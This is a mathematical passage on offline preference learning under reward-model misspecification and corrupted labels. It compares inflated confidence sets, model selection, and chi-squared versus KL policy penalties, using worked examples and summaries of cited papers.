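For linear rewards, the cost of inflation can be worked out for each policy. Suppose that the log records noisy reward differences, and that some member $\theta'$ of the class predicts every difference to within $\varepsilon$. The observation for pair $i$ is then $y_i=\theta'^\top u_i+e_i+\text{noise}$, with $|e_i|\le\varepsilon$. Write $M=\sum_i u_iu_i^\top+\lambda I$ for the unnormalized data covariance matrix. Least squares gives $\hat\theta=M^{-1}\sum_i u_iy_i$, so the errors $e_i$ shift the predicted gain along a direction $v$ by $\sum_i e_i\,v^\top M^{-1}u_i$. This shift satisfies

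$$\Big|\sum_i e_i\,v^\top M^{-1}u_i\Big|\le\varepsilon\sum_i\big|v^\top M^{-1}u_i\big|\le\varepsilon\sqrt n\,\sqrt{\sum_i\big(v^\top M^{-1}u_i\big)^2}\le\varepsilon\sqrt n\;\|v\|_{M^{-1}}.$$

The second step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the third holds because $\sum_iu_iu_i^\top$ is no larger than $M$. Approximation error therefore adds $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ to the unnormalized radius, which would otherwise stay near $\sqrt d$. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) prove a bound of the same form for a learner that collects its own data in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*. They note that when such a learner fits all its data, the added term makes the usual regret bound vacuous.

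Dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives the normalized version, in which the radius is $f+\varepsilon$ instead of $f$ and the allowance for a policy is $(f+\varepsilon)\|u_\pi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. Suppose rewards have a range of 1, so no policy can gain more than 1, and take $f=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$. If a policy adds one unit of a feature that differs by one unit in one of every 16 logged pairs, $\|u_\pi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ is 4 and the allowance is 0.28. If the feature differs in only one of every 1,600 pairs, the norm is 40 and the allowance is 2.8, which is more than any policy can gain.

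| Feature norm of the policy | Allowance now | Allowance with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

The second policy's allowance is now larger than any possible gain, so the learner can't prefer that policy to the reference policy. Even with unlimited data, the learner could choose it only if its estimated gain exceeded 0.8. Once the log is about six times larger, $f$ equals $\varepsilon$, and beyond that size, more data can't remove most of the allowance. A lower bound on the true gain has to subtract another 0.02, since $\theta'$ can be wrong by that much about the policy's responses.

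With preference labels, the radius grows by $\varepsilon/(4\gamma)$ instead of $\varepsilon$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of $\sigma$ over the possible reward differences. An error of $\varepsilon$ in a reward difference changes the predicted probability by at most $\varepsilon/4$, because the slope of $\sigma$ never exceeds $1/4$. Converting errors in probabilities back into errors in weights then divides by $\gamma$. If reward differences are at most 1, the factor $1/(4\gamma)$ is 1.27, so the two allowances with unlimited data become 0.10 and 1.02, and the learner can never choose the second policy, however good it is. If differences can be as large as 6, the factor is about 100.

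### Fitting only the informative comparisons

The inequality above can be much too cautious. For example, a feature can contribute the same amount to $\Sigma$ in two logs, so that the feature norm for adding one unit of it is 40 in both and the ellipsoid does not distinguish between them. In the first log, one pair in 1,600 differs by a full unit of that feature and nothing else. An error of 0.02 on those pairs shifts the feature's estimated weight by at most 0.02. In the second log, every pair differs by one fortieth of a unit. An error of 0.02 on each pair can then shift the weight by 0.8, because the fit extrapolates from small differences to a large one.

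A learner could avoid the loss by using the sum $\varepsilon\sum_i|v^\top M^{-1}u_i|$ itself as the allowance. Zhang and colleagues tested an online algorithm by Lattimore and colleagues that works this way, and it took more than seven hours to run 10,000 rounds, compared with 15 seconds for the standard method. An offline learner has a fixed log, so computing the sum takes one pass through the log for each policy it evaluates.

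Zhang and colleagues limit the widening by fitting only the data points that reduce uncertainty. Their algorithm adds a new point with features $x$ to the regression only if $\|x\|_{U^{-1}}$ is at least a threshold $\Gamma$, where $U$ is the matrix $M$ computed from the points already selected. Once the selected points determine a direction well enough, the algorithm ignores further points along it. Ignoring size limits inside the logarithm, it selects at most about $16\,d\,\Gamma^{-2}\log(1/\Gamma)$ points, however many rounds there are. The term $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ therefore stays bounded too, because $n$ counts only the selected points.

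Their guarantee holds if the approximation error is at most of order $\Delta/\sqrt d$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best option and any worse one. Above that order, they adapt a lower bound from Lattimore and colleagues to show that no algorithm can learn efficiently when there are very many options. In a simulation with 16 features, 100 options, an approximation error of 0.02 and a gap of 0.18, the standard method had a regret of 405 over 10,000 rounds. Selecting points with a threshold of $\Gamma=0.05$, close to $\Delta/\sqrt d$, reduced this to 236. But with $\Gamma=0.13$ the average regret was about 1,790, worse than with no selection, and the standard deviation was even larger than the average.

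Zhang and colleagues study online learning from numerical rewards, but the idea carries over to a preference log. The rule selects comparisons by their features alone, so it doesn't bias the labels that remain. It can also change the likelihood projection. Without the rule, on the earlier log of 100,000 comparisons, 100 of them between $a$ and $c$, the version space drops $r_2$ and the learner answers $c$. If each response has its own feature and $\Gamma=0.1$, the rule keeps about 100 comparisons of each kind. The comparisons with $b$ then lower the log-likelihood of $r_2$ relative to $r_1$ by only about 0.4, rather than 405, so the comparisons with $c$ determine which of the two fits better. The set drops $r_1$ and, in about 99 percent of logs, $r_3$ too, and the learner answers $b$ from 200 comparisons.

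Selection can't help when the log contains no comparison with $c$, or when every pair differs only slightly in the feature that a policy would change a lot. It also discards comparisons that would have reduced sampling error.

### A vacuous worst case in a correct class

Pessimism can be vacuous even without misspecification. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study a learner that must pick a good response from several candidates for a new prompt. Rewards are 0 or 1, the class contains the true reward, and the training log records which responses to past prompts were good.

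In one of their examples, every prompt has the same two possible responses, $y^{(0)}$ and $y^{(1)}$. For all prompts but one, $y^{(0)}$ is certainly good and $y^{(1)}$ may or may not be, and for the exceptional prompt the roles are reversed. The class contains every reward of this form, for every choice of the exceptional prompt. After any finite log, a new prompt could still be the exceptional one, so the remaining rewards include one under which only $y^{(0)}$ is good and another under which only $y^{(1)}$ is. The worst-case reward for each response is 0, so the pessimistic learner has no basis for choosing between them. Yet the problem is easy, since a learner that always answers $y^{(0)}$ can be wrong on only one prompt.

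The failure comes from taking the worst case separately for each response. A learner that takes the worst case over whole policies can do better if it knows how often each prompt occurs. Under any single reward in the set, always answering $y^{(0)}$ fails on at most one prompt, so this policy's guaranteed value is at least 1 minus the frequency of the most common prompt not yet in the log. If there are many prompts and each is rare, this is close to 1. Xie and colleagues similarly take the worst case only at the starting state, because penalties applied separately to each state and action can add up to too much pessimism.

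Pessimism for each response does work in another of Hanneke and colleagues' examples, where the responses to each prompt have a known order and all responses up to an unknown cutoff are good. Every reward that scores at least one candidate as good also scores the first candidate in the order as good, so the learner correctly chooses it. Learning a 0-or-1 reward from the log and then picking a response that it scores as good fails here, because the cutoffs for new prompts are unpredictable.

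### Radii inflated for corrupted labels

Work on corrupted data uses the same kind of inflation for a different purpose. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a linear reward class contains the true reward and that an attacker may alter a share $\rho$ of the logged pairs, including the responses themselves.

If the attacker can only flip labels, adding $2R\rho n$ to the slack keeps the true reward in the version space with the same probability as before, where $R$ bounds the reward difference that any reward in the class predicts on a pair. Flipping a label changes a reward's log-likelihood on that pair by the reward difference it predicts, so each flip changes the gap in log-likelihood between two rewards by at most $2R$. The added slack is again $s\,n$, with $s=2R\rho$. For $R=1$ and one label in a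 hundred flipped, $s$ is 0.02.

Mandal and colleagues prove a result of this form that also covers altered responses. For trajectories of $H$ steps, $d$ features and $n$ pairs, their slack per comparison is

$$6\rho H\sqrt d+\frac{2d}{n}\log\frac{Hn}{\delta}.$$

The factor $H\sqrt d$ is the largest total reward a trajectory can have under the weight limits. Only the second part shrinks with more data. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same radius for each agent in a problem where agents have their own rewards.

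Inflating the set for corruption and inflating it for misspecification use similar formulas but give different guarantees. With corruption, the inflated set contains the true reward, so the only drawback is the extra width. Under misspecification it contains only an approximation of the true reward, and if every reward in the class overrates the same response, no amount of inflation removes the overestimate.

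Both kinds of inflation can admit reward errors much larger than the slack, because the log-likelihood deficit grows with the square of the error in a reward difference. A slack of $s$ admits errors of up to about $\sqrt{8s}$ on evenly matched pairs. If one label in a hundred is corrupted and $s=0.02$, the set includes rewards that are wrong by about 0.4. This is why the regret bound that Mandal and colleagues prove for their best method with partial coverage is proportional to $\sqrt\rho$, apart from sampling error and factors for coverage, steps and features. If the log covers every feature direction well, they get a bound nearly proportional to $\rho$ without a confidence set. Nika and colleagues find the same contrast for how much agents could still gain by each changing its own policy. They leave open whether weaker coverage makes the slower rate unavoidable.

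Mandal and colleagues' slack can easily make the confidence set vacuous if used as written. Their class includes the reward with all weights zero, and a set with a slack of at least 0.693 per comparison always contains it. With one step and 1 percent corruption, $6\rho\sqrt d$ exceeds 0.693 once there are 134 features, fewer than the last layer of a typical language model has. Mandal and colleagues study how the regret scales and do not recommend the constant as a setting. A slack based on the actual range of rewards, such as $2R\rho$, would be much smaller when the attacker can only flip labels.

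Protecting against corruption can weaken protection against misspecification. Mandal and colleagues start from a trimmed fit, which maximizes the likelihood after discarding the share $\rho$ of comparisons that are least probable under the fitted reward. Suppose that one in 200 comparisons in the running example is between $a$ and $c$, which is often enough for the ordinary fit to choose $r_2$. A fit that trims 1 percent of the log chooses $r_1$ instead, because it discards as corrupted every comparison that $c$ lost, and these were the only evidence against $r_1$. A version space that scores all the comparisons, including the trimmed ones, still contains $r_2$, which fits the full log better than $r_1$ does. The learner then answers $b$, unless the slack is large enough to keep $r_3$ as well.

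## Choosing the widening when the error is unknown

Every inflated set depends on a number that the learner does not know. Xie and colleagues point out that their threshold requires the approximation error $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$, which they describe as a common requirement among methods based on version spaces. They suggest that model selection, which compares several settings on data, might deal with an unknown error, but they leave the question to future work. Methods for corrupted logs have a similar requirement. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) assumes that the learner knows the total amount of corruption.

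Model selection works well in supervised learning, where the test data resemble the cases the model will face, but an optimized policy may give responses that the log does not contain. *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (2021) studies the choice among linear classes and identifies three sources of error: approximation error, the statistical complexity of the class, and poor coverage. It proves that no selection method can balance all three optimally, although many supervised learning methods balance the first two nearly optimally.

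### Misfit on the logged comparisons

A learner can estimate how badly a class fits the comparisons in the log, but it needs to know both the class's loss and the lowest loss any predictor could reach. A loss of 0.65 per comparison could come from a poor class or from annotators who are almost evenly split.

One way to estimate the error is to fit a richer class and measure the loss of both classes on held-out comparisons. In the earlier example of length and padding, the best reward proportional to length has a loss of 0.570 per comparison. A richer model with a separate win rate for each of the two length gaps has a loss of 0.241, so misfit adds at least 0.33 per comparison to the first class's loss. In general, the difference is only a lower bound, since the richer class may be wrong too.

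Repeated labels don't depend on a richer class. Suppose two annotators independently label the same pair. Let $p$ be the true probability that the first response wins, $P_r$ the probability that reward $r$ predicts, and $y$ and $y'$ the two labels. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-P_r)(y'-P_r)\big]=(p-P_r)^2,$$

because the noise in one label is independent of the noise in the other. Averaging this product over pairs estimates the squared misfit, but slowly. For $r_2$ in the running example, which predicts a win rate of 69 percent instead of 73, the squared misfit is 0.0017 and the product has a standard deviation of about 0.2. The estimate would be two standard errors above zero only after about 55,000 pairs. If the learner knows that every pair has the same error, as when all the comparisons are between $a$ and $b$, about 470 labels are enough.

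Neither method yields the widening. In the running example, $r_1$ fits the comparisons of $a$ with $b$ perfectly, so both methods would give no inflation. Yet the learner needs a slack above 0.00405 per comparison to keep $r_2$. The log determines how much worse than $r_1$ each reward fits, but not which reward is accurate on $c$. Likewise, the $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ of Xie and colleagues is 0.04 for these three rewards, while the smallest squared error on the log is 0.

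### Two truths with the same log

Suppose the true rewards of responses $(a,b,c)$ are either $(0,1,-2)$ or $(0,1,2)$, and annotators compare only $a$ with $b$. The labels then have the same distribution in both cases, so any learning method chooses $c$ with the same average probability $q$. If it chooses $b$ the rest of the time, its expected loss relative to the best response is $3q$ when $c$ is worth $-2$ and $1-q$ when $c$ is worth $2$.

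| Choice | Loss if $c$ is worth $-2$ | Loss if $c$ is worth 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| always $a$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| always $b$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| always $c$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| $b$ with probability 3/4, $c$ with probability 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

No method can have a worst case below 0.75. For any $q$, weighting the two losses by 1/4 and 3/4 gives

$$\tfrac14\cdot 3q+\tfrac34\,(1-q)=\tfrac34,$$

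so at least one of them is 0.75 or more. Answering $a$ some of the time only adds to both. The sample size doesn't appear in the argument, so a million comparisons of $a$ with $b$ would not help.

The same argument applies to any rule that sets the widening from the log, because the log does not show whether $c$ is worth 2 or $-2$. If $c$ is worth 2, then $r_1$ is the true reward and the class $\{r_1,r_2,r_3\}$ is correct. With no widening, the learner eventually answers $c$, which is the best response. If $c$ is worth $-2$, the same learner loses 3. Widening by 0.05 per comparison prevents that loss because the learner settles on $b$, but if the class was correct, the learner then loses 1 forever.

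A learner that keeps both truths in its set answers $b$, which guarantees a gain of 1 over $a$. The mixture in the last row has a smaller worst-case loss but guarantees a gain of only 0.25. Pessimism is therefore reasonable when the value of $c$ is unknown, provided the set contains a reward under which $c$ is bad.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove a close analogue for corrupted logs in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In a version of their example, a log of 10,000 rewards contains 100 from one option, all equal to 1, and 9,900 from another, averaging 0.5. Either the rare option's reward is always 1, or it is always 0 and an adversary has altered one percent of the log. A learner whose loss goes to zero on every clean log has to choose the rare option, and it then loses 0.5 if the log is corrupted. Their theorem holds for any corrupted share up to one half, even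 if the learner knows how large the corruption would be but not whether it happened. With full data coverage, however, their robust method doesn't need to know the corrupted share.

### A panel of reward models

Several reward models trained on the same log often disagree about unfamiliar responses, so a learner might set the radius from their disagreement. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show exactly what this misses. They write the score that model $j$ gives a response as

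$$r_j(x,a)=q(x,a)+b_j(x)+e_j(x,a),$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b_j$ is an offset that is the same for every response to a prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that averages zero over the candidate responses. Take any function $h(x,a)$ that also averages zero over the candidates. Adding $h$ to the quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged, and so leaves the disagreement unchanged.

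The two possible truths, qualities $(0,1,2)$ and $(0,1,-2)$ for candidates $a$, $b$ and $c$, are an example. Suppose the three candidates are equally common, and let $h$ add $4/3$ to $a$ and $b$ and subtract $8/3$ from $c$. Adding $h$ to $(0,1,2)$ gives $(4/3,\,7/3,\,-2/3)$, which is $(0,1,-2)$ plus the constant $4/3$. If every member of a panel scores $c$ near 2, the members may all be accurate, or they may all overrate $c$ by about 4.

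Disagreement can even be larger when the error is smaller. Suppose each of four models has an error that is the sum of a shared part with variance $V$ and an independent part with variance $U$. The error of their average has variance $V+U/4$, while their expected disagreement is $3U/4$. Changing from $V=1$ and $U=0.04$ to $V=0$ and $U=1$ raises the disagreement from 0.03 to 0.75 but lowers the error variance from 1.01 to 0.25.

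Afrin and Shihab's repair is to measure quality from outside the panel. A single outside measure isn't enough, because its own noise looks like an error that all the models share. With two measures, $q+\eta_1$ and $q+\eta_2$, the learner multiplies the panel's apparent errors against each. Writing $\bar e$ for the error of the panel's average score,

$$\mathbb E\big[(\bar e-\eta_1)(\bar e-\eta_2)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\bar e^2\big],$$

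if $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ have mean zero and are uncorrelated with $\bar e$ and with each other. This is the same device as using two labels per pair. To remove the offsets, they take the difference between two candidates for the same prompt before multiplying.

The repair works because the outside measures supply information about $c$, so it fails if they share the panel's error. If both also overrate $c$ by 4, the errors cancel and the panel appears accurate. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend measures that work differently, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge model. Open-ended prompts usually have no verifier, and the two judge models they compared on such prompts produced rankings with a correlation of $-0.21$. The method also needs a lot of data. In their test on school mathematics problems, 80 pairs of candidates gave a bound too loose to use, and they estimate that about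 100,000 would be needed.

### Why learners that collect data can adapt

In a contextual bandit, a learner repeatedly sees a context, picks an option and observes that option's reward. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) shows how to handle an unknown approximation error in this setting without estimating it. Foster and colleagues remark that their measures of the error "do not appear to be estimable" without knowledge of the true mean losses. They run several copies of one algorithm, each tuned to a different guess of the error, and a master algorithm shifts towards the copies with lower observed losses.

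The guesses form a geometric grid, $e^{-1}, e^{-2}$ and so on. For 10,000 rounds there are nine copies, with guesses from 0.37 down to about 0.0001. Unless the true error is trivially small, one guess is within a factor of $e$ of it. A guess that is wrong by a factor $k$ multiplies the main regret from misspecification by roughly $(k+1/k)/2$, which is about 1.5 for $k=e$ and 5 for $k=10$, so a coarse grid is good enough. The adaptive method's regret bound still contains a term $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$, for $T$ rounds, $d$ features and an average error of $\varepsilon$. *Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) similarly removes the need to know the error in linear problems with adversarial losses, but adds a logarithmic factor to the bound.

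Safe-FALCON, by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, combines a single algorithm with a test. It refits its reward model in epochs of increasing length and checks whether the rewards it collects fall below what a nearly correct class would produce. If they do, it switches permanently to the earlier policy with the highest lower confidence bound. This bound is the policy's average reward in its own epoch minus an allowance, about 0.03 for 4,096 rounds with rewards between 0 and 1. The bound uses no reward class, so misspecification can't invalidate it. In the two-option problem where the unprotected algorithm's performance oscillated, Safe-FALCON detected the shortfall after the twelfth epoch, and its regret per round did not rise afterwards.

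Both methods judge a policy by the results of following it. Zhang and colleagues argue that offline learners can't adapt to unknown corruption because they lack such results. In their example, an online learner would try both options equally often, so an adversary could no longer concentrate its changes on 100 rewards. In the running example, the majority of five new labels comparing $a$ with $c$ would correctly show whether $c$ is worth $-2$ or 2 about 98.6 percent of the time.

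An offline learner can still use the geometric grid, the practice of judging policies instead of estimating the error, and the lower bound that needs no reward class. But it has to collect new labels first, because it lacks the feedback these methods require.

### Ways to set the radius

**Held-out tests** require no new labels, only some comparisons set aside. They can show that a class is wrong, but a good result covers only responses like those in the log. A harder test fits the rewards on part of the log and tests them on a different kind of response, such as the longest ones. A model can pass this harder test and still be wrong. In the earlier example where reward rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, a model fitted to responses under 150 words would correctly predict comparisons of responses between 150 and 200 words long, but would be wrong beyond 200.

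**A break-even calculation** also needs no new data. For each candidate answer, the learner finds the largest slack at which it still has a positive guaranteed gain. In the running example, the limit is 0.00405 per comparison for $c$ and 0.135 for $b$. These limits correspond to errors of about 0.18 and 1.04 in a reward difference, using the earlier conversion for evenly matched pairs. The designer still has to judge how large an error is plausible, but can see that the case for $c$ depends on the class being almost exactly right.

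**A sweep of the radius** trains one policy for each of several widenings and uses fresh labels to compare their responses with the reference policy's. Suppose the learner tries allowances for errors of 0.05, 0.14, 0.37, 1.0 and 2.7 in a reward difference. With a large log, the five settings lead to $c$, $c$, $b$, $b$ and $a$, so only $b$ and $c$ need testing against $a$, and 50 comparisons each would usually be enough. Smaller improvements need many more comparisons. If the best of five policies beats the reference 55 percent of the time, about 1,000 comparisons per policy give an 80 percent chance of detecting it, after correcting for testing five.

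Win rates also understate rare bad outcomes. A policy that answers $b$ 65 percent of the time and $c$ otherwise beats $a$ in 52 percent of comparisons, yet its average gain is $-0.05$. The sweep can choose only among policies that the reward class produces, so with rewards proportional to length, no radius leads to $b$.

**New labels on a policy's responses** are most informative if the policy was optimized against a narrow set. A learner with a wide set answers $b$, and labels on $b$ give no information about $c$. The learner should therefore optimize a policy against the narrow set and show its responses to annotators without deploying the policy. Unlike a bandit algorithm, this procedure doesn't send untested responses to users.

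The new labels need to be tested separately, because 100 comparisons with $c$, pooled with 100,000 old ones, were too few to keep $r_2$ in the version space. If a reward must instead fit the old log with a slack of 0.05 per comparison and separately fit the new labels with the ordinary slack, about three comparisons of $a$ with $c$ are typically enough to exclude the rewards that are wrong about $c$. If $c$ is worth $-2$, only $r_2$ remains and the learner answers $b$, and if $c$ is worth 2, only $r_1$ remains and the learner answers $c$.

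The test has to be repeated after each new optimization, because a policy that can no longer exploit one overrated response may find another. Each round requires new labels and training time. The test also depends on the annotators' judgement. If $c$ is a long answer with invented facts and annotators don't check the facts, they may prefer $c$, and the new labels would then support $r_1$.

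## Allowing for rewards outside the class

Inflating the confidence set cannot remove an overestimate that every reward in the class shares, because the inflated set still contains only members of the class. For example, if the class contains only $r_1=(0,1,2)$ and the true rewards of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are $(0,1,-2)$, the confidence set is $\{r_1\}$ at every sample size and every slack, so the learner always answers $c$. Larger classes can have the same defect. For instance, all of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models overrated formulaic answers.

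The alternative is to let the worst case leave the class. Take a reward $r$ in the confidence set $\mathcal R_\zeta$ and add an error function $u(x,a)$, which may be any function that respects a stated limit. Write $G_r(\pi)=V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_0)$ for the gain of $\pi$ over the reference policy under $r$. The lowest gain over all such sums is

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R_\zeta}G_r(\pi)\;-\;\max_{u}\big(\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[u]-\mathbb E_\pi[u]\big).$$

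The two worst cases can be computed separately because the limit on $u$ does not depend on $r$. The second term penalizes the policy and is zero for $\pi_0$.

This lower bound is valid if the set contains at least one reward $r'$ for which $r^*-r'$ is within the limit. The likelihood projection can be this reward, so the set can shrink around the projection as usual and no longer has to keep $r_2$. When the bound is valid, the chosen policy is again at least as good as the reference policy.

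### Three limits and the penalties they produce

The derivations below treat a single prompt. With many prompts, each divergence is an average over prompts.

**A limit at every response.** Suppose $|u|\le\varepsilon$ everywhere. Then

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[u]-\mathbb E_\pi[u]=\sum_a\big(\pi_0(a)-\pi(a)\big)u(a)\le\varepsilon\sum_a|\pi(a)-\pi_0(a)|=2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_0).$$

The total variation distance TV is the share of probability that must move to turn one policy into the other. The bound is exact, because $u$ can equal $-\varepsilon$ on the responses that $\pi$ gives more often than $\pi_0$ and $+\varepsilon$ on the rest. Values must be measured against the reference, because the worst $u$ for plain values is $-\varepsilon$ at every response, which lowers every policy's value by $\varepsilon$ and doesn't change which one is chosen.

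**A limit on the mean square.** Suppose the logged responses come from $\pi_0$ and the mean square of $u$ on them is at most $\varepsilon^2$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_a\pi_0(a)\Big(1-\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\Big)u(a)\le\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a)-\pi_0(a))^2}{\pi_0(a)}}=\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

The sum under the root is the chi-squared divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_0$. This bound is also exact, and is attained when $u$ is proportional to $1-\pi/\pi_0$. If a policy always gives the same answer, and the reference policy gives that answer with probability $p$, the divergence is $1/p-1$.

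**A limit on exponential moments.** For any function $f$, the Gibbs variational principle states that

$$\mathbb E_\pi[f]\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\log\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

Let $\bar u=u-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[u]$ and suppose that $\log\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e^{-\bar u/\eta}]\le\kappa$ for some $\eta>0$. Setting $f=-\bar u/\eta$ gives

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[u]-\mathbb E_\pi[u]\le\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\eta\kappa.$$

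The first term is the usual KL penalty. The constant $\eta\kappa$ doesn't affect the ranking of policies, but it matters when the learner decides whether to leave the reference policy, because improvement is guaranteed only if the KL-penalized gain exceeds $\eta\kappa$.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove a general form of this correspondence. Subtracting a convex penalty on the policy is equivalent to taking the worst case over a set of reward changes determined by the penalty. For a KL penalty of weight $\eta$, the set contains every reduction $\Delta r$ for which $\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e^{\Delta r/\eta}]\le1$. They treat a family of divergences in the same way, including half the chi-squared divergence. The KL penalty in ordinary language-model training therefore already protects against some rewards outside the class, though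 perhaps not against the errors that the reward model actually makes.

### The running example with one reward

For this example, the reference policy needs to give $c$ occasionally. Suppose it gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities $(0.495,\,0.495,\,0.01)$ and the logged responses come from it. The class still contains only $r_1$, whose error $r^*-r_1=(0,0,-4)$ has a mean square of $0.01\times16=0.16$, so $\varepsilon=0.4$ is just large enough. Under $r_1$ the reference policy has a value of 0.515.

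| Answer | Gain under $r_1$ | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Penalty | Guaranteed gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $-0.515$ | 1.01 | 0.404 | $-0.919$ | $-0.475$ |
| $b$ | $0.485$ | 1.01 | 0.404 | $0.081$ | $0.525$ |
| $c$ | $1.485$ | 9.95 | 3.980 | $-2.495$ | $-2.475$ |

The learner picks $b$ from the three fixed answers, with a guaranteed gain of about 0.08. No confidence set inside the class could have made it choose $b$. The guaranteed gain of $c$ is almost equal to its true gain, because the worst error for $c$ is nearly the error $r_1$ makes.

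If the learner may also mix answers, it gives $b$ about 95.5 percent of the time and $c$ the other 4.5 percent. This raises the guaranteed gain to 0.12 but lowers the true gain from 0.525 to 0.39. The penalty is large if the learner always answers $c$, but small if it only slightly increases $c$'s share from 1 percent.

The other two penalties do less well here. Adding the same constant to $u$ at every response does not change any gain, so the error $(0,0,-4)$ is equivalent to $(2,2,-2)$ and a uniform limit of $\varepsilon=2$ allows for it. The penalty is then 2.02 for $b$ and 3.96 for $c$, so the learner keeps the reference policy. A smaller $\varepsilon$ does not help, because the total variation penalty depends on how much probability moves, not where it goes.

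| Penalty | Amount for $b$ | Amount for $c$ | When the learner picks $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}$ | $1.01\,\varepsilon$ | $1.98\,\varepsilon$ | never |
| $\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | $1.01\,\varepsilon$ | $9.95\,\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ between 0.11 and 0.48 |
| $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | $0.70\,\eta$ | $4.61\,\eta$ | $\eta$ between 0.26 and 0.69 |

The last row leaves out the constant $\eta\kappa$. With that constant included and $\kappa$ computed from the true error, the total for $b$ is at least 1.08 at every $\eta$, which is more than $b$'s gain of 0.485. A well-chosen KL weight would lead the learner to $b$, but the bound would not guarantee that $b$ is an improvement.

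### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose replacing the KL penalty in preference learning with a chi-squared one. The learner maximizes the fitted reward minus $\beta\,\mathbb E_\pi[\pi/\pi_0]$, and this expectation equals $1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. The penalty is proportional to the divergence instead of its square root, but the two forms are closely related, since

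$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2}\le\beta\chi^2+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

for every $\beta>0$. Suppose that the fitted reward's mean squared error on the log is at most $\varepsilon^2$. Comparing the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ with a comparator $\pi$, whose divergence from $\pi_0$ is $\chi^2_\pi$, then gives

$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2_\pi}+\beta\chi^2_\pi+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

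With $\beta=\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{\chi^2_\pi})$, the right-hand side is $2\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2_\pi}$. The theorem of Huang and colleagues has the same three terms, but its $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ because they assume a correct class. Under misspecification, $\varepsilon$ shrinks only to the approximation error, so the bound stops shrinking too. The bound for $b$ in the example is 0.81.

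Their theorem assumes Bradley-Terry labels, pairs of responses that both come from the reference policy, and bounded rewards. It also assumes that the policy class contains the best policy under the penalized objective, which they describe as equivalent to a correct reward class. They prove a similar theorem for a version that fits a separate reward model, again assuming that the class contains the true reward, so neither guarantee covers misspecification. The inequality above does, but it requires a value for $\varepsilon$, and the approximation error is unknown, as noted earlier. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best $\beta$ from data even when the class is correct.

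For language models, the objective becomes a one-line change to DPO, called $\chi$PO. DPO scores a response by the logarithm of $z=\pi/\pi_0$, and $\chi$PO scores it by $z+\log z$. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty, which $\chi$PO keeps alongside the chi-squared penalty. A chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, and policies can then no longer be substituted for rewards.

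The chi-squared penalty limits how much the policy can favor rare responses much more tightly than the KL penalty does. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a weight of $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy makes a response at most $1+1/(2\beta)=6$ times as likely as the reference policy does, compared with the earlier factor of about 22,000 for a KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and four responses. The reference policy gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the size of the log. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0. The class contains only two rewards, which assign these two values in opposite ways. With a probability that does not shrink to zero as $n$ grows, neither rare response appears in the log. The two rewards then fit equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong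 one. For $n=1{,}000$ and a KL weight of 0.072, the resulting policy gives the worthless response about half the time. A chi-squared penalty of the same weight reduces this to about 0.4 percent. In a related construction, they show that DPO's loss is at least of order $1/\log n$ at every weight, whereas $\chi$PO's loss is of order $1/\sqrt n$ with a suitable weight.

They also trained models to summarize text from the TL;DR dataset. At a standard setting (weight 0.05, one pass through the data), $\chi$PO won 56.5 percent of comparisons and DPO won 55.8 percent, a difference within the error of three runs. After four passes, $\chi$PO won 48.0 percent and DPO 38.0 percent. With a weight of 0.005 and four passes, $\chi$PO won 51.6 percent and DPO 0.5 percent. Bad settings lowered the win rate far less with the chi-squared penalty, although $\chi$PO also got worse with more passes at the standard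 weight. The experiment doesn't separate approximation error from sampling error.

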